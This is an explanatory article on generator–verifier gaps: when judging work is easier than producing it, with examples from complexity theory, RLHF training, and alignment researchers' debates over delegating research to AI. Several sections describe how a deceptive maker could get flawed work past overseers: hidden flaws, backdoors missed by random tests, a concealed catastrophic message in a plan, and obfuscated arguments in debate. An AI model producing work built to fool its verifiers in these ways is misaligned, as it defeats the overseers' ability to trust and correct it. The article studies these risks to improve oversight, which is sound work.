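# Generator–verifier gaps: when judging an answer is easier than producing it

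## What it means for checking to be easier than doing

A generator–verifier gap is a difference between how well or easily someone can produce an answer to a problem and how well or easily someone can judge one. The generator is the person or system that produces a candidate answer, and the verifier is the person or system that judges it. A verifier that is a person, or a model giving an opinion, is more naturally called a "judge". The two roles may belong to two people, a machine and a person, or a single machine. People who write about the gap usually assume that judging is easier.

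Developers train artificial intelligence systems partly by rewarding answers that a judge approves of, so if judging is easier than producing, people can train and supervise systems that outperform them. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research agenda written mostly at DeepMind, explicitly assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. It adds that "easier" could refer to labour, effort, the number of insights required, or difficulty in the formal sense of computational complexity theory. These can differ a good deal for the same task, and an argument that starts with one of them can end up relying on another.

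### Cost, skill and knowledge

Checking an answer can be easier than producing it in three separate senses. It can take less time or computation, require less skill, or require no information that only the maker has.

Checking a Sudoku solution is easier than producing one because it takes less work. As the AI researcher Jason Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a solver has to try many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid is trivial. The checker only has to look for repeated digits in nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. This doesn't depend on a difference in ability, since an expert who could have solved the puzzle herself still saves most of the time by checking a finished grid instead. It doesn't depend on private information either, since the solver and the checker both have the puzzle and its rules.

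Checking can take less skill than doing, as another of Wei's examples shows. A team of engineers needs many years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Even if the check took months of clicking through every page on every kind of phone, the layperson would still be judging work that she could not begin to do. However, she can judge only the behaviour she sees, so she can't tell whether the site stores passwords safely, which the engineers know.

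A car repair is hard to check only because of that last problem. The owner can confirm in a minute, with no mechanical skill, that the car starts and the noise has gone. But the owner can't tell whether the car needed the new part, because only the mechanic saw the old one in place. A retired mechanic collecting the same car couldn't tell either. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, describes a related case in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). Nutritional supplements often lack the benefits or ingredients that their sellers claim, and most buyers, having no laboratory, can only take the pills and see how they feel. These buyers could at least pay to find out more. Once the old car part has been scrapped, the owner may not be able to find out at any price.

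Knowledge can also make judging easier than producing. When Leike spoke about *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), an audience member brought up digital signatures, which everyone can verify but which are very hard to produce without the secret key. Leike had just pointed out that with handwritten signatures, writing your own is much easier than working out whether a given scribble is yours.

### Tasks where checking takes as long, or longer

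The consultant John D. Cook observes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that people tend to assume checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing it, because they picture the checker repeating the work. They are sometimes right. Wei gives the examples of adding two 900-digit numbers, where checking often means doing the addition again, and some data-processing programs, where following another person's code takes as long as writing one's own.

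What breaks the symmetry is a test of the answer that bypasses the derivation. Cook's examples are good ones. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and hands over the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but one multiplication settles whether a proposed pair is right. A proposed solution to a differential equation goes back into the equation, and it doesn't matter how the solver hit on it. (Complexity theorists study this kind of difference under the names P and NP.)

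Checking can also be no easier than answering when there are few possible answers. Leike and colleagues concede that their assumption fails for yes-or-no questions. Judging whether "yes" is correct means answering the question. They think checking becomes easier again when the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce.

Some tasks take longer to check than to do. Wei notes that fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing it. He also points out that anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population.

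These reversals depend on what counts as producing an answer. Filling a Sudoku grid with arbitrary digits is quicker than checking it, but this isn't considered a reversal because the task is to produce a correct grid. Similarly, a writer who wanted to be sure that every statement in the essay was true would have to do much of the fact-checker's work first. Wei compares the effort of producing a candidate answer, correct or not, with the effort of judging it. This is often the comparison that matters for AI, since a machine can generate plausible candidates with little compute and people may be left to check them.

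Preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and a good set of tests makes it quick to check a program, even where reading its code would be tedious. This preparation, which Wei calls front-loading, moves the work to whoever writes the key or the tests. The prepared check may also cover less than the original question. *LLM verification* (2025), a set of notes on the economics of checking with AI, distinguishes whether code passes a specific test from whether it fulfils a specification, which it lists as hard to verify. A program can pass the test and still fail the specification on an untested input.

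### A verifier's two kinds of error

So far a verifier has simply been right. Real ones make mistakes, and they make them in two directions, by rejecting right answers and by accepting wrong ones. Suppose a verifier goes through 100 answers, of which 40 are right:

| | Accepts | Rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

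The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, here 12 of 60, or 20%. Of the 48 accepted answers, 36 are right, so using only accepted answers raises the share that are right from 40% to 75% without producing any better answers.

The 75% depends on the share of answers that are right as well as on the verifier. Suppose the same verifier, with the same two rates, judges a harder batch in which only 10 of 100 answers are right. It accepts 9 of those and 18 of the 90 wrong ones, so two thirds of the answers it accepts are wrong. Verifiers therefore look worse on hard problems even when their two rates haven't changed.

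The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A stricter verifier might accept only 10 of the 40 right answers and 1 of the 60 wrong ones. It would reject three quarters of the right answers, but 10 of the 11 answers it accepted would be right, about 91%, and where candidates are easy to produce, one can generate more of them. In the discussion of his post *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike said that precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) matters much more to him than recall (another name for the true positive rate), because extra computation can make up for poor recall.

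### How verdicts train a machine

The main argument uses a few terms from machine learning. A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by continuing the text after it. Sampling means drawing an answer at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out behaviour, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to receive more. A reward model is a second model that developers train to score answers, usually by predicting what a human judge would prefer. In training from human feedback, people judge some of a system's outputs, a reward model learns from their judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the system to score well with the reward model.

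In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed that human comparisons could be used to train systems to play video games and control simulated robots. They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognize the behaviour they want but cannot necessarily demonstrate it. Non-expert contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. Each comparison took three to five seconds on average.

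The reward model assigned a number to each moment of a clip. If the numbers add up to R₁ for one clip and R₂ for the other, the predicted probability that the person prefers the former is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

which is the idea behind chess ratings, where a difference in points predicts who will win. The researchers adjusted the reward model until its predictions fitted the recorded choices as well as possible, allowing for a 10% chance that a person had answered at random. Meanwhile the system practised against the current scores, and clips of its latest attempts went back to the contractors. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. For most of the standard tasks between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time was enough, and a simulated robot learned a backflip from about an hour of it.

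This is good evidence for an advantage in skill. A contractor who could not have said how to move a single joint could still see which of two attempts looked more like a backflip. But backflips are easy to judge, because almost everything that matters about them is visible.

### The delegation argument

Leike and Paul Christiano, two of the authors of that experiment, have since argued that people could hand much harder work to AI. The work they care about most is alignment research, which seeks ways to make AI systems act as their users intend. In outline the argument goes like this:

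1. AI systems will produce work that people could not produce themselves, or not in the time available.
2. People can still tell good work from bad, if necessary with the help of other AI systems.
3. People's verdicts select which work to use, or train the AI to produce more work of the kind that passes.
4. So people can rely on the work that comes out.

Leike's 2022 essay makes the fullest case that judging is easier than producing. Most people can compare smartphones, though hardly anyone can build one. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could not play in. Companies assess their employees with far less effort than the jobs take. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, may take over 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews together take about 12, yet separate committees agree on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

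The smartphone buyer and the spectator show that judging can take less skill than doing. The conference reviewers are researchers themselves, so their example mainly shows that judging can take less time and effort. It doesn't show that people can judge work beyond their own ability. The 77% agreement also needs some discounting, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree about 63% of the time, and committees that agree can both be wrong. None of this refutes Leike, who presents the examples as suggestive and says they do not prove the principle for alignment research.

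Whether checking must take less skill than doing, or only less time and effort, depends on how capable the AI is assumed to be at producing work. Leike notes that people would gain even from AI systems somewhat worse than themselves at producing research, provided that people could spend their own time on evaluation. In that case, it is enough for checking to take less time and effort. Once the AI produces work that no person could have produced, the human judge is by assumption less able than the AI, so the argument requires checking to take less skill than doing.

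Judging also requires knowledge. A reviewer who doesn't know where to look may miss a flaw they have the skill to recognize. In his 2023 talk, Leike expects that people will not reliably evaluate a whole code base written by a language model. But if another model assists by identifying the line and the input on which the code fails, a person can confirm the bug far more easily than find it. He imagines people evaluating some tasks alone, training an assistant on those tasks, using that assistant to evaluate harder tasks, and so on. He admits that knowing when to trust the assistant is an open problem.

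Under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he separates two claims. The strong one is that unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad, or at least avoid accepting bad ones. He thinks this is unlikely. He is generally optimistic about the weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

Christiano's version is broader and rests more on experience of research. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment. Christiano wrote there that verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain" of research and development. He expects AI systems to speed up research by generating ideas, recognizing problems with them and proposing changes. The machines therefore do part of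 the judging in his version too. In the discussion of Leike's post, he is more guarded about alignment itself, which he places somewhere in the middle between fields like mathematics, where the gap is massive, and fields that rest on complicated judgments, where it is small. He says that whether delegating alignment work is easier than doing it depends on how well people can evaluate claims about alignment.

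Selecting and training depend mostly on how much work each verdict takes, because they need many verdicts. According to Leike, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with around 50,000 human comparisons. That is practical when a comparison takes minutes. At 12 hours each, the figure for judging a conference paper, the same number of verdicts would take 600,000 hours. Producing an answer can take nearly a hundred times as much work as checking it, and checking can still take too much work to train on directly. This is a large part of why developers use reward models.

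People can rely on a verifier only if it accepts few enough wrong answers on the work that the AI actually submits. That does not follow from "easier" in any of the three senses, because "easier" only compares two jobs. Judging might be much easier than producing for the verifier in the table, yet a quarter of the answers it accepts are still wrong. In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who expects delegation to go badly, suspects that Christiano's underlying belief is the stronger one that verification is generally easy, and says that delegation would make sense to him if he shared it. A commenter who sides with Christiano objected that the claim had only ever been comparative, so hidden defects in the things people buy would count against it only if making better versions from scratch were easier than noticing the flaws. The objection is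 correct about the word "easier", but it does not settle how many wrong answers a judge may accept before people can no longer rely on the work. That depends on how much harm a single accepted error could do.

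## Finding and checking solutions in complexity theory

Computational complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty by how many steps a computer needs to solve it. They mostly study decision problems, which are yes-or-no questions about an input, such as whether a given Sudoku puzzle has a solution. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign lecture slides *co-NP, Self-Reductions* (2015) give the standard definition of the class P. A decision problem is in P if some algorithm always answers it correctly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps never exceeds some polynomial in the length n of the input, such as n² or 5n³.

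A decision problem is in the class NP if every input whose answer is "yes" has a certificate, a piece of extra information of polynomial length that lets a verifier confirm the answer in polynomial time. No certificate may pass the check when the true answer is "no". If the problem is to decide whether a Sudoku puzzle has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. The definition does not require a certificate showing that a puzzle has no solution.

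Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and run the fast algorithm that solves the problem. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also in P.

### A formula with 50 variables

The standard example is satisfiability. The input is a formula consisting of clauses about true-or-false variables, such as "x₁ is true, or x₂ is false, or x₇ is true". A solution gives every variable a value so that at least one condition in each clause holds.

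With 50 variables there are 2⁵⁰ possible assignments, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tried a billion of them per second could need 13 days to get through them all, and ten more variables would raise that to 36 years. Checking one assignment means reading the clauses once. If there are 200 clauses with three conditions each, that is at most 600 conditions to look up, which a patient person could do with a pencil in about an hour. (The 13 days are the cost of a crude method. Practical solvers rule out huge numbers of assignments at once, and a formula this small rarely troubles them.)

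Suppose someone has an oracle, an imaginary device that always determines correctly whether a partial assignment can be extended to a solution. She starts with the blank assignment, and the oracle returns "yes", so a solution exists. She then sets x₁ to true and calls the oracle again. If it returns "yes", she keeps that value. If it returns "no", she sets x₁ to false, since a solution exists and none has x₁ true. She repeats this for the remaining variables. Each call after the first fixes one variable and halves the number of assignments left, so she has a complete solution after about 50 calls.

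Theorists call this a search-to-decision reduction: a fast algorithm for telling whether a formula has a solution would also give a fast way to find one. The same holds for all NP-complete problems, which are the hardest in NP in the sense that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield fast algorithms for the whole class. In *The Complexity of Decision Versus Search*, from the early 1990s, Bellare and Goldwasser examined whether it holds for every problem in NP. This is not obvious, because fast tests can show that a large number is composite without finding any of its factors.

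A checker of finished assignments helps far less than the oracle. If exactly one assignment works, and the searcher can learn about the formula only through the checker, each rejection rules out a single candidate, and she should expect to make more than 500 trillion attempts. More generally, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) note in an appendix to *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that finding an answer with only a checker can take a number of calls that grows exponentially with the length of the input. Similarly, a thief may have to try all 10,000 combinations of a four-dial bicycle lock if it only opens or stays shut, but at most 40 settings if each dial clicks at the right digit.

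Judging partial work is therefore much harder than judging finished work. The oracle's answer for the blank assignment already settles whether the formula has a solution. For satisfiability, then, judging partial assignments is about as hard as finding complete ones, and only complete assignments are easy to check. Similarly, the ease of checking a finished research result doesn't much help a supervisor decide whether a half-finished project is worth continuing.

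### What a proof that P ≠ NP would establish

In late November 2026, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, and that nobody had publicly settled it. That month, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had earlier lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, satisfiability with three conditions per clause takes time exponential in the number of variables.

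Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than n, the number of variables. If the exponent were the square root of n, for instance, going from 100 variables to 400 would raise it from 10 to 20, whereas trying every assignment would raise it from 100 to 400. That would be much faster, but still not polynomial time. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) noted that OpenAI's version would neither establish P = NP nor provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. According to Enter's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, when OpenAI announced its version in October, outside experts, including two of the people behind the Exponential Time Hypothesis, had not finished reviewing it.

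Aaronson regained one percentage point in November, when both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* stresses that it is a separate problem and that, according to Anthropic's documentation, software had checked Anthropic's proof but no human mathematician had.

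A proof of P ≠ NP would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every satisfiability formula. This result concerns only the worst case, so an algorithm could still be fast on nearly all the formulas people want to solve.

Polynomial time is also only a rough guide to whether an algorithm is practical. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps counts as fast, though it would be useless even on an input of length 2. An input of length 10,000 needs only about 22,000 steps with an algorithm that takes 1.001ⁿ steps, yet that algorithm counts as slow. A proof that P = NP might likewise have little practical use. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

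The most important limit on using P ≠ NP to argue that checking is easier than doing is that NP, by definition, includes only problems whose "yes" answers have short checks. John Wentworth, a critic of delegation, argues that people who treat P ≠ NP as evidence that verification is generally easier have overlooked this selection. He is right, because the conjecture implies only that some problems that are easy to check are harder to solve than to check. It doesn't indicate how many of the tasks people care about are easy to check.

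Some precisely stated problems seem to fall outside NP. Someone who claims that a formula has exactly 4,812 solutions can list them all, but there is no known short certificate that rules out a 4,813th. Complexity theory can't yet classify the question of whether a proposal for aligning an AI system will work, because nobody has managed to state it as a computational problem.

When a certificate exists, a judge can safely delegate the problem. A simple program can check the certificate, so the judge doesn't need the solver's skill or have to trust the solver.

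### Tasks where producing is the easy part

Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one depends partly on how many right answers there are. Chandak and colleagues observe that if there is only one, anyone who can produce it can check a candidate by comparing the two. If there are many, a candidate that differs from the produced answer may still be right, so comparing them is not always enough.

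Producing a right answer gets easier as right answers make up a larger share of the candidates. A generator can draw candidates at random and run a checker on each until one passes. On average, the number of attempts equals the number of possible answers divided by the number of right ones, so if a tenth of all candidates are right, it takes ten attempts.

Their example of a reversal is producing two graphs that are not isomorphic. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Producing a non-isomorphic pair is trivial, since one graph can be drawn with three lines and the other with four. But an arbitrary pair may have equal numbers of points and lines, and with 20 points there are more than 10¹⁸ ways to relabel them. Clever methods avoid trying them all, but checking such a pair still takes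 far more work than producing a non-isomorphic one.

Chandak and colleagues claim more than is known when they call this judgment NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP. Most theorists doubt that it is. They also note that having many right answers doesn't always make checking hard. For example, half of all whole numbers are odd, and the last digit shows whether a given number is odd.

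Wentworth gives a more extreme example, in which the task is to write a computer program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. Anyone can do this with a single line that prints a word. But no algorithm, however long it runs, can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

Suppose a program H could always tell whether a given program halts. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code, loops forever if H predicts that D will halt, and halts if H predicts that D will loop forever. Either way H is wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

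In this example, the maker needs only one program and can choose an easy one, which would be just as easy to judge, while the judge has to handle any program that anyone might submit. The same is true of the graphs, since a pair in which one graph has three lines and the other has four takes only a moment to check. So the example shows that judging every submission correctly is a much larger job than making one program, but it doesn't show that the programs people would naturally write are hard to judge.

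### Two replies to the halting example

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objects that P and NP are classes of problems, and that a problem doesn't come with one fixed way of proving answers. If any valid proof system is allowed, she argues, checking can't be harder than generating. Her construction goes as follows:

1. Take a decision problem, a valid proof system for it, and an algorithm A that finds a proof of "yes" whenever one exists and otherwise reports failure.
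2. Define a new proof system in which every proof is blank.
3. Let the checker in the new system run A on the input, and accept if A finds a proof.

Checking a proof in the new system takes no more work than generating one in the old system. Kosoy calls this part trivial because it just means that everything in P is also in NP. In her view, the substantial claim is that some problems have a proof system in which checking proofs is feasible, but none in which generating them is.

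The construction is valid, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's example, because Kosoy's generator is given a program and has to prove that it halts, whereas Wentworth's generator chooses the program. The construction also can't be applied to halting, because the algorithm A it requires doesn't exist. If A found a proof for every program that halts and reported failure for every other, it would decide the halting problem. Where A does exist, the checker with the blank proof just runs A again, which doesn't help a person overseeing an AI system that can run A when she can't.

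Other commenters replied that the judge doesn't have to judge every program. She can require a checkable proof that the program halts, and reject any program that comes without one. A program with no loops and no calls to itself obviously halts. If there is a loop, the maker might show that a counter starts at 100 and falls by one on each pass, and that the loop ends when the counter reaches zero.

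This reply works for halting. The judge will reject some programs that do halt, which lowers her true positive rate, but if she checks the proofs correctly, she will never accept a program that doesn't halt. The maker must now find a program that has such a proof. That is still trivial when any halting program will do, but it may be a good deal harder when the program also has to do something useful.

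The policy is less safe when the supporting argument is in ordinary prose. The judge can still return whatever puzzles her, but that doesn't protect her from work that convinces her and is wrong. Wentworth's rejoinder was that a maker who wants bad work accepted will look for exactly such cases. Many claims that matter also cover every possible input, as when a maker claims that a program has no security flaw, and short proofs of those are harder to come by. (A written proof isn't the only kind, since a checker who can question the maker and pick her questions at random can confirm some claims that have no known short certificate.)

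### When the maker holds a secret

Sometimes an answer is hard to check only because its maker has withheld information. Suppose the task is to produce a number that is the product of exactly two large primes. The maker can pick two primes and multiply them, but a judge who sees only the product has no publicly known way to tell quickly, on an ordinary computer, whether it has two prime factors or three. Checking is therefore harder than producing the answer, the reverse of Cook's example, where the task was to recover the primes from the product.

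This depends on factoring being hard, which nobody has proved and which would not follow from P ≠ NP. Basu and Sabin note that even if P ≠ NP, AI could find shortcuts for the particular problems behind modern encryption. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Every call* that he had heard endless rumours of AI laboratories being able to break encryption now in use. He took the rumours seriously but had no specific information that the laboratories could do this.

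If the maker also hands over the two primes, the judge can easily check the number by multiplying them and running a fast test on each to confirm that it is prime. The primes serve as a certificate. Requiring them creates no extra work for an honest maker, because she had them before she computed the product.

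## Confirming a flaw and certifying that there is none

One example can prove that something has a flaw, just as two primes can prove that a number is their product, because the judge only has to check that example. If a calendar program crashes on 29 February, one run with that date proves that it has a flaw. But "the program has no flaw" is a claim about every possible input, so no single run can prove it. Logicians call the first kind of claim existential and the second universal.

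Some universal claims are easy to check because they cover few cases. A finished Sudoku grid, for example, has only 27 rows, columns and boxes. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to try. Sometimes a short argument covers every case at once, such as the proof that the sum of any two even numbers is even. But a program can be free of flaws even if no one has such an argument.

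The formal counterpart is the class coNP, which is defined like NP except that every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", must have a certificate. One example is the question of whether a formula is false under every assignment of its variables. A single assignment that makes the formula true proves that the answer is "no". A "yes" answer sometimes has a short proof too, for instance when the formula requires x₁ to be both true and false, but no known kind of certificate is short for every formula that is always false. If one exists, NP and coNP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

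Wentworth gave his halting example in a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. A commenter on the post described the question of whether a plan is free of a hidden, catastrophic message as "more co-NPish than NP-ish". Anyone who found such a message could point to it, but people shown a harmless plan can't easily confirm that it contains none.

### What 300 clean tests establish

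Testers often run a program on random inputs. If the program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. A program that fails on 1% of inputs or more therefore has at most a 0.99³⁰⁰ chance, or about 0.049, of passing 300 tests, so 300 clean tests bound the failure rate at about 1% with 95% confidence. Bounding the rate at p with the same confidence takes roughly 3/p tests, so a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

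The bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A program that handles 300 American addresses correctly may still fail on most Japanese ones. It also gives no protection against an input that an adversary chooses. Suppose a programmer has hidden a back door that opens only for one 64-bit code. A random test has a chance of about one in 18 quintillion of hitting that code. The failure rate is far below 1%, as the tests indicated, but the programmer can use the code to get in every time.

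Tests also help only if someone recognizes a failure when it occurs. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, experts checked the system's ratings, including errors the researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. An objection therefore multiplied the odds that a rating was wrong by 4.4 (44 divided by 10), while an acceptance multiplied the odds that it was right by only 1.6 (90 divided by 56).

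### Christiano and Wentworth on hidden flaws

In the discussion of Wentworth's post, Christiano answers that people can ask AI systems to find flaws rather than to guarantee that there are none. He grants that verifying that arbitrary software is secure is much harder than writing secure software, because the defender has to check every place where an attacker could have hidden a weakness. But he says that when someone correctly points out a particular weakness, the claim is quite easy to verify in practice. So people can ask another AI to look for weaknesses, then judge its findings themselves.

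Christiano also thinks that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching fraud, not a guarantee. Wentworth had argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried the same penalty.

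Relying on checks that catch only some cheating is reasonable where a penalty can outweigh the gain. If an inspector catches one fraud in ten, fraud stops paying once the penalty is more than nine times the gain. But the penalty doesn't undo the harm from the nine frauds that succeed, so a one-in-ten chance of detection isn't enough when a single success would be disastrous.

Wentworth's main reply was that an adversary will look for flaws that people can't confirm even when somebody points them out. Christiano asked for an example, such as a vulnerability whose existence is hard to verify. Wentworth answered that he would usually expect not to notice such cases if they existed, and that even someone who was shown one would struggle to recognize it. The lack of known examples would then be very weak evidence that they are rare. He offered the unreliability of juries as indirect evidence,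 since it suggested to him that one lawyer can point out a hole in another's case and the jurors may still be unable to verify it. Another commenter noted that juries might also go wrong because they misunderstand or ignore their instructions.

Christiano replied that some flaws are harder to confirm than others. People can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and for flaws that only specialists can confirm. If unconfirmable flaws were common, one would expect to find plenty of these intermediate cases. In software, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can also prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some results from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

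For software, Christiano has the stronger argument. His evidence applies less well to an argument that some training method will keep an AI honest, because nobody can settle whether it will by breaking into a system. A critic may also know exactly what is wrong and still fail to make others understand it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that sound plausible and take so long to refute that the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression.

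### An experiment with deliberately hidden flaws

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested whether critiques from a language model help people find flaws. The model had learned from human examples to criticize summaries of one aspect of a longer text, such as a story's setting. Paid labelers had to write as many different criticisms of a summary as they could, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others also saw eight of the model's critiques, minus any duplicates, and could adopt or edit them. These critiques were ranked by the model's own estimate of their helpfulness.

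Each question had three summaries: one written by the model, one written honestly by a person, and one in which the same person deliberately hid a flaw. Six labelers each took one summary, so each summary had one labeler with help and one without.

Assisted labelers reported more flaws, but they might have done so by adopting bad critiques. The researchers therefore asked the writers of the misleading summaries to describe the flaw they had hidden and check whether the labelers had found it. Labelers found it 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without, each with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The writers also judged whether the labelers' criticisms were valid, and considered about the same share invalid with assistance (29%) as without (27%). The average number of valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

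This supports Christiano's claim that people can confirm flaws they would not have found. But the assisted labelers still missed more than half of the hidden flaws, and ordinary labelers had hidden them, rather than a capable AI practiced at deceiving judges. The task was also easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, and Saunders and colleagues warn that the benefit might not carry over to harder tasks. They add that for some questions, no easier question will help. For example, judging a proposal to solve climate change may require answers to complex economic questions, and those may require predictions about the effects of climate change.

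### Finding and fixing flaws one at a time

Even if people can confirm every flaw that an AI reports, they still have to decide when to stop looking. A commenter on Wentworth's post described a loop in which the AI reports a problem, people fix it, and the AI reports another. People want to be able to trust the AI when it reports that nothing is wrong, but that report is again a universal claim. The commenter added that two problems may each be easy to fix alone but hard to fix together. For example, a medical test can avoid false positives by always coming back negative, or false negatives by always coming back positive, but avoiding both is much harder.

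The loop cannot by itself establish that an answer has no flaws. The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on how likely the critic was to find a flaw if there was one. Researchers can estimate this likelihood by planting errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93.

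Suppose a paper contains ten errors and a critic has an independent 71% chance of catching each. The critic would find all ten only about 3% of the time. At 93%, the figure for all the systems together, the chance of finding all ten rises to 48%. These critics are useful, but a paper they have checked may well still contain errors.

Repeating the search helps only if the critic misses errors partly by chance. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. An omission has no faulty sentence to point to, and a reader must look through the whole paper to confirm that it never mentions something. If this is why the systems missed the omissions, further runs of the same systems would miss them too. Litvak did not measure how often the systems objected to correct passages, and it is not known how closely his planted errors resemble those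 in real papers.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In *Debate update* (2020), Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that arises even when the critic knows that the work is wrong. They tested debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. People played all the roles, as stand-ins for future AI systems and their overseers. They report that a dishonest debater could often construct what they call an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong.

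The honest debater can then say only that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one. If one of 10,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The judge can't just believe a debater who claims there is an error somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long argument that is correct.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody is known to have factored it, though a fast test shows that it is not prime. In a slightly adapted version of their example, a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factor between 1 and some number X, and none between X and its square root. One of these claims must be false, since the smaller of the two prime factors lies below the square root, but the honest debater doesn't know which. If she could always tell, she could find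 the factor in about 1,000 steps by repeatedly halving the range.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is unusually hard. But as far as they could tell, they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and these were harder to distinguish from honest arguments than the factoring one. To construct such an argument, a debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. She argues that the subclaim is true and supports her answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. If her answer is wrong, her argument soon rests on several false claims, and she doesn't know which they are.

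Obfuscated arguments undermine the plan of asking another AI for flaws because the critic never finds the flaw, so people have nothing specific to confirm. Wentworth worried about a different failure, in which a critic finds a flaw but people are unable to confirm it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that the opponent of an obfuscated argument can do no better than guess at random, and says that how to avoid the problem is an area of active research.

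### When a failed search can stand in for a certificate

A critic's failure to find a flaw can be strong evidence that the work has no serious flaws if the critic would very probably have found and reported any that existed, including those the maker tried to hide. The judge must also be able to confirm valid critiques and dismiss invalid ones, since otherwise a dishonest critic could get any work rejected. Planting flaws can test both the critic and the judge, but only on the kinds of flaws people think to plant.

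To refute an obfuscated argument, the critic also needs a way to find a flaw without knowing where to look. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would turn up a flaw if the conclusion were false. That requires the argument to be short enough to search, or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the difference. Suppose people will accept a claim if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and the maker lists 66 that supposedly qualify. If the claim fails, at most 49 papers qualify, so at least 17 of the 66 are false entries. A critic who checks one of the 66 at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false entry, and eleven checks will find at least one more than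 95% of the time. If the maker instead lists only 50 papers, a single false entry would remove the majority, and the critic may have to check all 50 to find it. Under the paper's proposed rules, the critic can object that an argument is too sensitive to single errors, and the maker loses if the objection is correct.

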